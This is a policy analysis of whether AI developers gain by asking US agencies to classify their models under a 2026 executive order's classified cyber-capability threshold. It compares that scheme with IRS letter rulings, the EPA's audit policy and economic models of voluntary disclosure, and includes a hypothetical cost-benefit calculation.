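# Incentives for AI developers to refer their own models for regulatory classification

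## What it means for a developer to refer its own model

Regulatory classification sorts products, transactions or firms into legal categories that carry different duties. A new medicine must go through clinical trials before sale, while a vitamin pill usually need not. A firm usually knows which category applies. When it does not, it can decide for itself and risk being wrong, keep quiet and see whether the authority notices, or ask the authority. Self-referral is a firm's request that an authority decide which category its own product, deal or model belongs to.

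The clearest case in artificial intelligence (AI) is Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order created a class of "covered frontier models", AI models whose cyber capabilities (roughly, skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software) pass a threshold that the government sets in secret. It also provided for developers to ask whether a model they are still building belongs in that class.

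The background to the executive order is a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could discover thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Breaking Defense reported in *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) that Anthropic held back the model's release and gave a preview to 150 cyber defence organisations, hoping they could patch the vulnerabilities before criminals or foreign states found them. The order turns a similar arrangement into a standing procedure.

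### Why a developer may not know its model's class

A U.S. developer of AI models cannot find out which class applies by reading the rule, as firms normally do, because the government decides who is covered through a classified benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the criteria, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standard-setting. The order also does not define its terms. The meaning of "advanced cyber capabilities" seems likely to emerge from the classified process, according to WSGR Data Advisor, the blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

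It is slightly unclear how much of this is secret. The order calls the benchmarking process "classified", but provides for officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the threshold is classified too. The threshold may also change, so a developer that learned it could not be sure it still applied months later. The law firm Cooley observed in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) that the agencies must "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, presumably to keep up with the frontier, and contrasted this arrangement with the published criteria of the EU's AI Act.

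Some of the uncertainty comes from the model. Further training changes what a model can do, and a company's own testers find only the abilities they think to look for. So even a developer that has the benchmark might misjudge a model that is still in training.

The White House has not published the framework that implements the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework limits the class to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither phrase clearly. If that is right, developers of open-weight models know that their models are excluded. These developers publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can run it.

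### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to build a benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA is the country's signals intelligence agency, and CISA helps defend civilian federal networks. The three agencies had to consult several White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would more usually write a technical standard.

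Under section 3(a), these agencies develop the classified benchmark and determine the threshold at which a model should count as a covered frontier model. The Director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. On a close reading, the director decides where the threshold lies. Cooley and WSGR Data Advisor both read the sentence as meaning that the director also decides whether individual models meet it. The scheme probably works that way, since somebody has to apply the threshold, but the wording does not settle it. A designation is an authority's decision that a particular model or product belongs to a regulated class.

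Section 3(b)(i) covers self-referral. The framework would let developers "engage the Federal Government to determine" whether models under development meet the designation, so a developer can ask before the model is finished. The clause does not name an office to receive the request or an official who must answer it, and it does not list what the developer should send.

Once a model is covered, section 3(b)(ii) lets the developer give the government pre-release access to test it for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before publication, but the government's access can start earlier than that. If a company plans to release its model to trusted partners on October 1 and to the public six weeks later, the government's access could start on September 1, about ten weeks before the public release.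 The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners can have the model before the public does.

The length of the window was the main dispute before the signing. An earlier draft had 90 days, and Trump called off a planned ceremony in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Breaking Defense quoted David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, as saying that the cut to 30 days allows companies to comply "without delaying new model releases". That holds for a company that would have spent those weeks on its own final tests anyway, but it is less obvious for one that is racing a competitor and would otherwise have released its model.

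Under Section 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. A trusted partner is an organisation that receives a covered frontier model before its general release, with the stated aim of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. The order sets no criteria for the choice and no way to resolve a disagreement. A lawsuit over public records gave some indication of how selection works. The government's index of withheld documents, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), includes 28 records that identify trusted partners to AI companies. The government says it is withholding them because it drew the partners from confidential customer lists. If so, the developers' existing customers have an advantage in selection. Ropes & Gray had already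 raised the possibility of a tiered market in which some companies get the most capable models early.

Finally, section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The clause limits only what officials may do under section 3 and leaves their other powers unchanged. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called the administration's conduct a stark contradiction of the order. The conduct did not contradict the order's wording, because the department relied on a different power. The complaint is more persuasive about how free a developer is to say no.

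### What the order leaves out

A developer that refers its own model has no date by which it will get an answer. WSGR Data Advisor identified this as a source of uncertainty for development planning, and a late answer could be of very little use to a company whose model is weeks from release. The agencies may also lack enough staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as building the benchmark.

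The order also gives developers no right of appeal. Its general provisions state, as is standard in executive orders, that it creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States. A developer that disagrees with its designation would therefore have to find another law to sue under, and would have to argue about a test it may not be allowed to see.

Asking also does not earn a safe harbour, meaning protection from later action in return for having asked or filed. Suppose the government tells a developer that its model is not covered, the developer releases the model, and criminals then use it to break into a hospital's computer systems. The order does not shield the developer for having asked first. It also does not stop officials from using what they learned from the request for other purposes, such as export controls, for which WSGR Data Advisor considers a covered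 model a strong candidate. The order's requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure apply to access to covered frontier models, so on a literal reading they do not protect a request about a model whose status is still undecided. The unpublished framework may well close this gap, but a developer outside the White House briefings has no way to check.

A developer that never refers its model faces no penalty under the order. Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), noted that the order also doesn't guarantee that staying out will have no consequences, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. Ropes & Gray also expects market pressure, since participation may become the standard of care by which other developers are judged once most large ones take part. Senator Warner's bill, the Secure AI Development Act,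 would replace voluntary access with mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

### Self-referral, self-classification, designation and access

Discussion of the order tends to run self-referral together with three other things that a developer or the government might do.

In self-classification, a firm decides which class applies and acts on that decision without asking the regulator. A taxpayer does this by deducting an expense and filing the return. An AI developer could do something similar by scoring its model on public hacking tests, concluding that the model falls well short of the frontier, and releasing it. The order does not forbid this, but the developer's conclusion has no standing with the NSA, which uses its own benchmark.

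The government can also designate a model without a request from its developer. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Section 3(a) supports him, since it does not make assessment depend on the developer's consent. But officials need the company's cooperation to benchmark a model that nobody outside the company can use, and WSGR Data Advisor found nothing specific in the order on how they might obtain a model from a developer that declines. (It added that the president keeps other powers to demand information, and that the Biden administration had used one of them, the Defense Production Act, on model developers.) An uninvited designation is therefore most likely after release, when the NSA can presumably use the model as any customer would.

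That puts the NSA in a weaker position than an authority with a call-in power, which is the power to open a case on its own initiative against a firm that did not come forward. Section 3 lets the government attach a label, but not summon the developer, demand the model or delay its release.

The order treats pre-release access as a further step, separate from the question of whether a model is covered. A developer may ask, learn that its model is covered, and then decline to provide access. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because benchmarks have to be run on the model itself. If officials need to test the model to answer the question, the developer must give them some access before it knows whether the class applies.

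### Three older processes and four points of comparison

Voluntary designation of AI models has almost no track record, but governments have answered requests of this kind in other fields for decades. Tax authorities issue advance rulings on how they will treat a transaction. Governments also review foreign investment for national security risks. In the United States, the parties to many deals can choose whether to notify the reviewing committee, which can also review deals it wasn't notified of. Regulators of medical products, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, advise firms that are still developing a drug or device and will rule on request whether a borderline product is a drug or a device.

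These processes can be compared with the order on four features. One is take-up, the share of eligible firms or cases that use a voluntary process. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Smaller developers may also stay out. Semafor, in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), reported worries that firms outside the briefings would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. Outsiders will have trouble measuring take-up because the threshold is secret, so they can't tell how many models were eligible.

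When a developer refers its own model, confidentiality depends on who can see what it discloses. The material could include the model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. The Congressional Research Service noted that a federal store of such details would attract attackers.

Binding effect is how far an authority must stand by its answer, for whom, and for how long. A taxpayer seeking a ruling can set down the facts of the transaction in writing, but a model that is still in training when its developer asks about it will have changed by the time it is released. The order does not provide for an answer of "not covered" to remain valid after another month of training or a revision of the benchmark.

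The last feature is strategic behaviour, meaning that firms use a process to their own advantage, for example by choosing when to ask or how much to reveal. A common form is withdrawing a request before the authority answers, often because the firm expects an unfavourable answer. The order has no rule on withdrawal. A developer could withdraw its request, but the NSA would still know about the model and could still designate it.

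## How a developer decides whether to ask

Whether a developer gains by asking depends a good deal on what it already suspects about its model. If the model is plainly weak at hacking, a formal answer may be welcome but changes little. If the model recently found hundreds of serious software flaws, the developer can guess the answer and will want to know what it gains by having the NSA confirm it.

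### A simple decision rule

The following calculation, which is original to this report and uses hypothetical figures, shows how these considerations combine. A developer is about to release a model and can first ask whether it is covered. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | What it stands for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | the developer's own probability that its model is covered | varies |
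| k | the cost of asking, such as staff time and exposure of secrets | 5 |
| d | the cost of designation, such as delay and closer official attention | 40 |
| s | the value of any protection that designation brings | 0 |
| v | the value of a "not covered" answer, for example in reassuring customers | 10 |
| q | the chance that the government acts against a covered model whose developer did not ask | 0.1 or 0.4 |
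| F | the developer's loss if the government does act | 200 |

The value of s is zero because the order offers no safe harbour. The export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026 give some idea of what F could be.

A developer that asks pays k whatever the answer. With probability p it learns that its model is covered, and then it bears the cost d and enjoys the protection s. Otherwise it gets v. A developer that stays silent pays nothing at first, but if its model is covered it runs a risk q of losing F. Asking removes that risk, so the expected loss qF counts as a gain from asking. Asking pays when

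p(qF + s − d) + (1 − p)v > k

The next table gives the developer's net gain from asking, after paying k, for several values of p.

| Probability that the model is covered (p) | Net gain if q = 0.1 | Net gain if q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.3 | −4 | 14 |
| 0.5 | −10 | 20 |
| 0.9 | −22 | 32 |

When q is 0.1, a developer that releases a covered model without asking expects to lose $20 million, half the cost of designation. A developer that is sure its model is covered loses by asking, while one that is sure its model is not covered spends $5 million on an answer worth $10 million. The break-even probability that the model is covered is one sixth. Developers below it ask and those above it do not, so the NSA sees the models that least need its attention. Officials might mistake this for success, since requests would keep arriving and most would end in "not covered". When q is 0.4,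 the expected loss is $80 million, twice the cost of designation, and every developer asks.

Collecting the terms in p turns the condition into v + p(qF + s − d − v) > k. The expression in brackets is a developer's gain from asking if its model is covered (qF + s − d) minus its gain if the model is not (v). If this difference is negative, asking becomes less attractive as p rises, and the developers who ask probably don't have a covered model. If it is positive, the developers most likely to have a covered model have the strongest reason to ask.

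In the example with q at 0.4, the gap is positive but every developer still asks, because even one certain of hearing "not covered" gets back more than it spent. If v is only $2 million and q is 0.3, developers ask only when p is above one sixth. The NSA would then receive fewer requests, but they would come from the developers it most wants to hear from.

A government could get more requests by making the "not covered" answer more valuable, for example by letting developers advertise it. Doubling v to $20 million, with q still at 0.1, raises the cutoff from one sixth to three eighths. Raising v has no effect on a developer that is sure its model is covered, because that developer does not expect to receive v. To get that developer to ask, the government has to raise q above 0.225, offer protection worth more than $25 million, or bring the cost of designation below $15 million.

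In one respect, the formula overstates how much the order encourages developers to ask, because it assumes that asking removes the risk of losing F, which the order does not promise. If officials could act against a designated model as readily as against one whose developer kept quiet, asking would not reduce that risk, and only developers with p below one tenth would ask, however large q became. The possibility of designation without a request strengthens the incentive to ask. If the NSA had an even chance of labelling a silent developer's covered model anyway, at the same cost to the developer, silence would save only half of d on average, and with q at 0.1 the cutoff for p would rise to one half.

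### Why taxpayers often prefer not to ask

Taxpayers have faced a similar choice for decades. In the United States, a taxpayer planning a transaction can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for an advance ruling. Most tax scholars call this procedure indispensable, but taxpayers rarely use it. In 2007 the IRS issued 1,436 such rulings, while taxpayers filed more than 79,000 internal appeals. Givati (2009) tried to explain the low number of rulings in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*. Fees and waiting time are part of the reason, but Givati thought they could not explain numbers this low, and looked at how asking changes the taxpayer's position.

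The most obvious effect of a request is to raise the chance of inspection. The IRS audits around 1% of returns, while a request guarantees that someone at the agency will look at the transaction. This matters less to very large corporations, because in some industries the IRS audited all of them in 2004. But an auditor may miss one doubtful item in a huge return, and a request would draw attention to it.

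A taxpayer that requests a ruling also faces a more expert examiner, because the national office issues rulings and district offices conduct audits. Examiners can err in either direction, and taxpayers appeal only the errors that cost them money, so on balance they do better with an examiner who makes more mistakes.

Givati assumes that the IRS cares about revenue and argues that it will therefore be stricter with taxpayers who ask for a ruling. The agency publishes its rulings with the names removed. The statute denies them the status of precedent, but lawyers and courts cite them, and the IRS has a duty to treat similar taxpayers alike. A lenient ruling can therefore cost it revenue from many other taxpayers, while a lenient audit stays private.

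The last disadvantage of asking first is that it can make the taxpayer's threat to sue less believable. In Givati's example, a transaction would earn a taxpayer $100,000 before tax. The tax is either $20,000 or $80,000, and a court would choose the higher figure with probability 0.8, so the expected tax in court is $68,000. The taxpayer could do a different deal instead and keep $40,000. If it asks first and the IRS answers $80,000, it takes the other deal, because going ahead and suing would leave it only $32,000 on average. If it has already gone ahead when the IRS demands $80,000, the other deal is no longer available, so it sues, because paying would leave it only $20,000. The IRS may then give way if it fears an unhelpful court precedent.

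Givati found two reasons for a taxpayer to ask the IRS for a ruling. The first is that a ruling removes the risk of penalties, but that risk is small, since a taxpayer with a reasonable reading of an unclear law is rarely penalised. The second is that a taxpayer who asks implicitly threatens to abandon the transaction if the answer is bad, which may persuade the IRS to be lenient. The threat helps only when the IRS would collect less from whatever the taxpayer did instead.

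In the tax case, F is hardly larger than d. A taxpayer that doesn't ask and then loses an audit usually owes the tax it would have owed after an adverse ruling, plus interest. So qF stays below d unless detection is almost certain, and the main reason left to ask is the value of a favorable ruling. Givati's exceptions fit this reading. When a company spins off a division and the deal fails to qualify as tax-free, its shareholders owe tax on a dividend, the company owes tax on a gain, and the shareholders may sue the managers. Companies do ask for rulings on spin-offs, because they would lose far more by being wrong than by getting an adverse ruling.

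The argument is persuasive about motives, but Givati inferred them from the rules and the low totals, without data on how individual taxpayers decided. Some parts of it also apply to AI better than others. Asking would bring much more extra scrutiny to a little-known company with an unreleased model than to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose releases the NSA will notice anyway. The point about expertise applies well, since few organisations can judge a model's hacking ability better than the NSA. Precedent matters less if the answers stay secret. Acting first may still help a developer, because officials could hesitate to pull a model that many businesses already depend on, although the Commerce Department did not hesitate for long in June.

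### When silence counts as bad news

Givati's taxpayers can safely stay silent because the IRS draws no conclusion from their silence. A classic result in economics suggests that people should often lose more by staying silent. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who can withhold information about a product. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument in the same year.

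Suppose that products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, that sellers have proof of quality that they can hide but not fake, and that buyers pay what they think a product is worth. If buyers assume that a silent seller is average, they pay 50, and every seller above 50 shows its proof. The remaining silent sellers average 25, so buyers pay 25, and the sellers above 25 show their proof too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by showing proof.

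Every seller will reveal their quality only if showing proof costs nothing and buyers know the seller has it. Robert Verrecchia relaxed the first condition in 1983. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and showing proof costs 10, sellers below 20 stay silent. Buyers pay 10 for a silent seller's product, so a seller at exactly 20 ends up with 10 either way. Ronald Dye relaxed the second condition in 1985. If half of all sellers have no proof to show, buyers can't tell them from sellers who are hiding proof of poor quality, and sellers with proof of quality below about 41 stay silent.

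Both exceptions apply to AI developers. Asking costs k and may lead to d. Many developers also do not know whether their models would meet a secret threshold, so officials cannot tell a developer that is hiding something from one that has never run the tests. A developer could even avoid testing to stay honestly ignorant. Before release, the NSA may not know that a model exists, in which case it cannot infer anything from the developer's failure to ask.

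In practice, unravelling often stops short even without a secret threshold. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reviews evidence from consumer goods, where makers of healthier food tend to label it voluntarily and makers of less healthy food often do not. It applies the same reasoning to model cards, in which developers describe a model's test results and limits, because developers can choose which results to include.

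Some firms volunteer bad news. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) combines several standard theories by giving each firm a private cost or benefit of disclosure that outsiders cannot see. Uncertainty about that cost, as well as its size, can lead firms to disclose unfavourable information systematically. For instance, a developer hoping for defence contracts might ask for classification even though it expects designation. This private benefit belongs in s, and officials would have trouble estimating it.

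A suspicious buyer pays less, which hurts the seller immediately, but a regulator's suspicion hurts a developer only if the regulator acts on it. Suppose that developers' estimates of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that q is 0.1, so that those below one sixth ask. The average probability among the silent rises only from 50% to 58%, so silence barely distinguishes a developer. In this example, silence hurts developers only if the NSA responds by examining silent developers more often, and all of them ask once q passes 0.225.

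### Reporting oneself under threat of enforcement

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models when people who have done something harmful will report themselves. In the model, an authority examines a fraction of the population and fines anyone it finds to have committed the harmful act. It offers a smaller, certain fine to those who come forward. People who committed the act report it if the certain fine is no larger than the chance of examination multiplied by the fine for being caught. If the authority examines one person in ten and the fine for being caught is $1,000, they report themselves when the certain fine is $100 or less.

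Offering a fixed fine to people who report themselves does not weaken deterrence, because the act costs $100 on average either way. It saves the authority work. If 300 people in a population of 1,000 committed the act and reported it, the authority would examine one tenth of the remaining 700, which is 70 people, instead of 100. People who dislike risk also benefit, since they exchange an uncertain fine for a fixed one. But the authority must keep examining some of those who report nothing, because if it stopped, nobody would accept a fine.

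A developer that is sure its model is covered makes nearly the same comparison as Kaplow and Shavell's offenders. Leaving aside k and s, it asks when qF is larger than d. Unlike those offenders, a developer may not know its own class. The more serious difference is on the government's side. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority chooses both fines and can always set the fine for confessing just below the expected fine for staying silent. The NSA controls only part of d, because much of the burden of designation depends on release schedules and on what other agencies do with the information. It does not control F either, since section 3 of the order contains no penalty.

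### What US firms did under the EPA's Audit Policy

The closest real test comes from environmental law. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives penalties when a facility promptly discloses a violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The agency also gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. Repeated violations and those that did serious harm do not qualify. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reported that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Some had failed to file reports or label hazardous materials properly, and others had shipped hazardous waste to unauthorised sites.

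*Coerced Confessions* (Toffel and Short, 2008), which used a comprehensive data set on the policy, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if the EPA had selected them for a compliance incentive programme. In one such programme, the agency wrote to small steel mills, inviting them to report violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections". Such a letter raises a firm's estimate of q before any extra inspections take place.

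*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy but whose violations had come to light in the same period. The choice of comparison group may explain much of the disagreement with other studies. Regulators often find violations by inspecting, so the second group had probably faced more inspections than ordinary companies, which would tend to hide an effect. Toffel and Short cite a 2005 study by Stretesky and Gabriel that partly avoids this problem by looking at inspection levels across industries and regions, and found that companies in heavily inspected ones were more likely to disclose.

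On balance, the evidence suggests that firms come forward when they think they are likely to be caught. There is weaker evidence that they disclose significant violations. Toffel and Short also cite work by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico suggesting that firms do not use the policy for such violations, because the terms are unfavourable to them. This roughly matches the example with q at 0.1, where the scheme attracts requests mainly from developers with little to disclose.

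The EPA insisted that reporting a violation did not replace inspections, though it left open the possibility of fewer. Toffel and Short's 2007 study of the Clean Air Act found that regulators did reduce their scrutiny of facilities that had reported themselves, especially those with good past records. These facilities' compliance also improved afterwards, so the leniency may have been reasonable. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), concluded that regulators treated a self-report as a sign that a firm policed itself well and shifted their enforcement effort elsewhere.

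The same could happen with AI models. If a developer has dealt openly with the NSA, officials might be more patient the next time something goes wrong, and s would then be above zero even though the order offers no safe harbour. But firms would have to see this happen to others before they could count on it, and they would have few chances to see it, because the NSA deals with a handful of frontier developers, mostly in secret, while the EPA deals with thousands of facilities.

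### What rivals learn from a request

Competitors may also be watching what a developer discloses. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) is among the first formal studies of AI developers' voluntary disclosures to take this seriously. In its model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but a rival may take it as a hint that the laboratory is ahead and bring forward its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses most from this, so it stays silent more often. The rival knows this, so it treats a warning as somewhat weaker evidence of a lead.

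In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger issue a warning, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Raising the reward for reporting increases the two shares to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. Ding concludes that rewards need a cap, and that adding any reward to the laboratory's own interest in avoiding accidents is worthwhile only when that interest is small.

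When Ding adds the option of warning defenders privately, which protects somewhat less than a public warning, the share of public warnings that lead the rival to speed up falls from 60.61% to 8.33%. The share stays low because advanced laboratories can now leave the public channel if the rival speeds up too often. If many of them left, a public warning would no longer suggest a lead, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. Both types of laboratory report more than before, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. Ding chose the numbers behind these percentages for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

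A request to the NSA resembles Ding's confidential channel, except that a developer can ask about its model's class without firm evidence of danger. If rivals never hear about the request, a leading developer has one less reason to avoid it. Designation is harder to hide, because some of the trusted partners will also be customers of its competitors. Publicity may not always hurt the developer. Ding recalls that OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos as "fear-based marketing", and if customers came to treat the "covered" label as a mark of quality, d would shrink. The gap in the order's confidentiality requirements matters more here, because they don't protect the request, which is the part a developer with a large lead would most want to keep from its rivals.

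## US tax rulings and advance pricing agreements

Executive Order 14409 doesn't specify what happens when a developer withdraws its request or how long an answer remains valid. The IRS has had decades to write rules on both points for two processes. The first is the private letter ruling, the type of advance ruling that Givati studied. The second is the advance pricing agreement, in which the agency settles for several years how a multinational company may price trade between its own units. Taxpayers rarely request a ruling, but companies wait years for a pricing agreement.

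### A letter ruling from start to finish

The current rules on letter rulings appeared in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) and took effect on December 29, 2025. Before filing a request, a taxpayer can seek a meeting or call, known as a pre-submission conference, with lawyers in the IRS's Office of Chief Counsel, which writes the rulings. The lawyers hold these conferences at their discretion, and only with taxpayers that identify themselves and intend to file. They generally want to see a draft request first. Nothing they say binds the IRS. If the taxpayer then decides not to file, the lawyers may send a memorandum with their views on the issue to the officials who would examine its tax return. A taxpayer therefore cannot consult the office anonymously, and it discloses information before paying any fee.

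A ruling request must contain a complete statement of the facts, including the business reasons for the deal, along with copies of the contracts and an analysis of how the facts bear on the legal question. The taxpayer signs it under penalties of perjury. It must also disclose earlier requests on the same or a similar issue, including any the taxpayer withdrew. The IRS strongly encourages taxpayers to point out legal authorities that go against their position. It estimates that the paperwork takes 80 hours on average. The standard fee is $43,700, payable in advance. Taxpayers with gross income below $400,000 pay $3,450, and those with gross income between $400,000 and $10 million pay $9,775.

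Within 21 days of the request reaching the right branch, an official contacts the taxpayer and, where possible, says what ruling he or she will recommend. If the ruling seems unlikely to be fully favourable, the official says whether minor changes to the transaction would help. The taxpayer is entitled to one conference and has no right of appeal.

Near the end, the official tells the taxpayer the office's conclusion orally. If it is unfavourable, the taxpayer has ten days to withdraw the request before the IRS issues the adverse ruling. After a withdrawal, the office keeps the papers and refunds the fee only if it thinks a refund is appropriate given the time its staff have spent. It also generally sends a memorandum, which may include its views on the issue, to the officials who would examine the taxpayer's return. It generally sends no memorandum if it had not yet formed an adverse opinion,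 or if the taxpayer states in writing that it is abandoning the transaction.

A taxpayer that learns the answer will be unfavorable and drops the deal therefore loses little beyond the fee and the preparation costs. One that withdraws its request and goes ahead with the deal anyway will probably face an examiner who knows what to look for, which sharply raises q (the chance that the authority acts against a silent firm) in the decision rule set out earlier. The process suits taxpayers who would change their plans if the answer were unfavorable.

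A taxpayer that withdraws its request and goes ahead with the transaction still gets some benefit, because it has no adverse ruling to attach to its return and none is published. Since taxpayers can withdraw requests that are going badly, the published rulings presumably lean towards favourable answers and probably make the IRS look more lenient than it is.

### What a ruling binds

Only the taxpayer that received a ruling may rely on it, except that a company's shareholders may use the company's ruling to work out their own tax on directly related items. A competitor with an identical deal gets no protection, and neither does another client of the same lawyer.

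The ruling matters most when an examiner reviews the return. The examiner checks that the return follows the ruling, that the taxpayer described the controlling facts accurately, that the deal went ahead substantially as proposed, and that the law has not changed. If all of this holds, the examiner should apply the ruling. An examiner who thinks the ruling is wrong has to send the matter back to the Office of Chief Counsel before going further.

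The IRS may revoke a ruling that it finds to be wrong or that no longer matches its views, unless the ruling was part of a closing agreement, which is a more formal settlement with the agency. New legislation, a Supreme Court decision or new regulations can also end a ruling. Revocation usually applies only to the future. The IRS generally will not revoke a ruling retroactively if the taxpayer asked about a proposed transaction, relied on the answer in good faith and would be harmed by the change, and if the law is still the same. If the arrangement continues over time, such as a series of payments, the taxpayer normally stays protected for payments made between the ruling and the revocation. A taxpayer that completes the deal before the ruling arrives is not protected from retroactive revocation, because it did not rely on the ruling.

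The IRS will revoke a ruling retroactively if the taxpayer misstated or left out a controlling fact, or if the facts at the time of the transaction were materially different from those in the request. This is because a ruling applies only to the deal the taxpayer described. Suppose a company obtains a ruling that a spin-off is tax-free after stating that it has no plan to sell the new company, when it is already negotiating a sale. The IRS never ruled on the deal that took place, so the company is in much the same position as if it had not requested a ruling.

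The same rule covers a continuing arrangement whose controlling facts change, which is roughly the position of an AI model in training. If the NSA's answers to developers carried the same terms as the IRS's rulings, an answer of "not covered" would stop protecting a developer once its model had changed materially, and the developer would have to guess which changes were material.

### Publication and the questions the IRS will not answer

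The IRS publishes its rulings, so each request must include a statement of what the taxpayer wants removed from the public copy. To remove anything beyond names, addresses and identifying numbers, the taxpayer must bracket the text and give a legal ground for each deletion. If the IRS proposes to publish something the taxpayer wanted removed, the taxpayer has 20 days to protest.

The NSA would find it hard to publish its answers this way. A tax ruling with the name removed usually reveals little about who asked, because there are millions of taxpayers. With only a handful of frontier AI developers, a description of a model detailed enough to be useful would probably identify the company, and it might also reveal something about the classified threshold.

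The IRS also publishes non-exhaustive lists of areas in which it ordinarily will not rule, often because the answer depends more on facts than on law. It ordinarily declines to rule on an issue that is already under audit or in court for the same taxpayer, and it will not give trade associations rulings on behalf of their members. It can refuse because it lacks staff, provided it treats everyone who asks the same question alike. It generally will not issue a "comfort" ruling on a point that published law already settles. When the office declines to rule, it generally alerts the taxpayer's examiners, as it does when a taxpayer withdraws a request.

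The IRS does not rule on hypothetical situations or on alternative versions of a plan. Without this rule, a taxpayer could submit ten variants of a deal and find the limit of what the IRS allows. The same rule would be especially useful to an agency with a secret test, such as the NSA, because a developer could otherwise find the threshold by asking about ten versions of a model.

The IRS is also cautious about new questions and generally will not rule on an issue that it cannot readily resolve before it issues regulations or other guidance. In May 2019, the IRS said that it and the Treasury had been studying whether companies could use the tax-free spin-off rules to separate an established business from a newer venture that had not yet earned income. An owner of such a venture, perhaps a drug company with nothing yet on sale, would have had more reason than most to want an answer.

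### How few taxpayers ask, and what fees have to do with it

Very few taxpayers get a ruling in a given year. Givati counted 1,436 rulings for 2007, while the IRS's *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2024* (2025) recorded about 13.4 million returns from corporations and partnerships in fiscal year 2024. If the number of rulings had stayed at its 2007 level, there would be about one for every 9,400 of these returns, and some of those rulings would go to individuals and estates. The true rate is probably lower, since the Office of Chief Counsel reported in January 2021 that the number of rulings had declined. The highest plausible figure comes from the IRS's estimate that 3,956 taxpayers a year will use the current procedure, or about three for every 10,000 business returns. That estimate also includes taxpayers asking to change an accounting method.

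Tax Court figures help explain why so many taxpayers choose not to ask for a ruling. In fiscal year 2024 the court closed 23,280 cases in which the IRS had sought $4.7 billion in tax and penalties. Taxpayers ended up owing $1.8 billion, or 39% of that, mostly through settlements. Taxpayers thought these disputes worth contesting, so the figure is a poor guide to the typical audit. But it fits Givati's account of why a taxpayer can do better by acting first and bargaining later.

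In *How IRS Fee Increases Are Hurting Tax Compliance and Administration*, Brady and Kallash-Kyler (2024) of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a think tank that campaigns for lower taxes, attributed low demand for letter rulings to rising fees. In their 2010–2023 data, requests fell from 1,228 in 2014 to 48 in 2023, while the fee for taxpayers with income above $1 million doubled from $19,000 to $38,000. But the counts come from an IRS table on guidance for tax-exempt organisations, so they do not cover all letter rulings.

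Even among the requests that were counted, the timing fits the fee explanation poorly. The strongest evidence for it is that requests fell by two thirds in 2015, when the top fee rose by about half. But in 2021 the top fee rose by 27% and requests fell by only 2%. In 2022 and 2023, requests fell by 24% and then 27%, although fees did not change.

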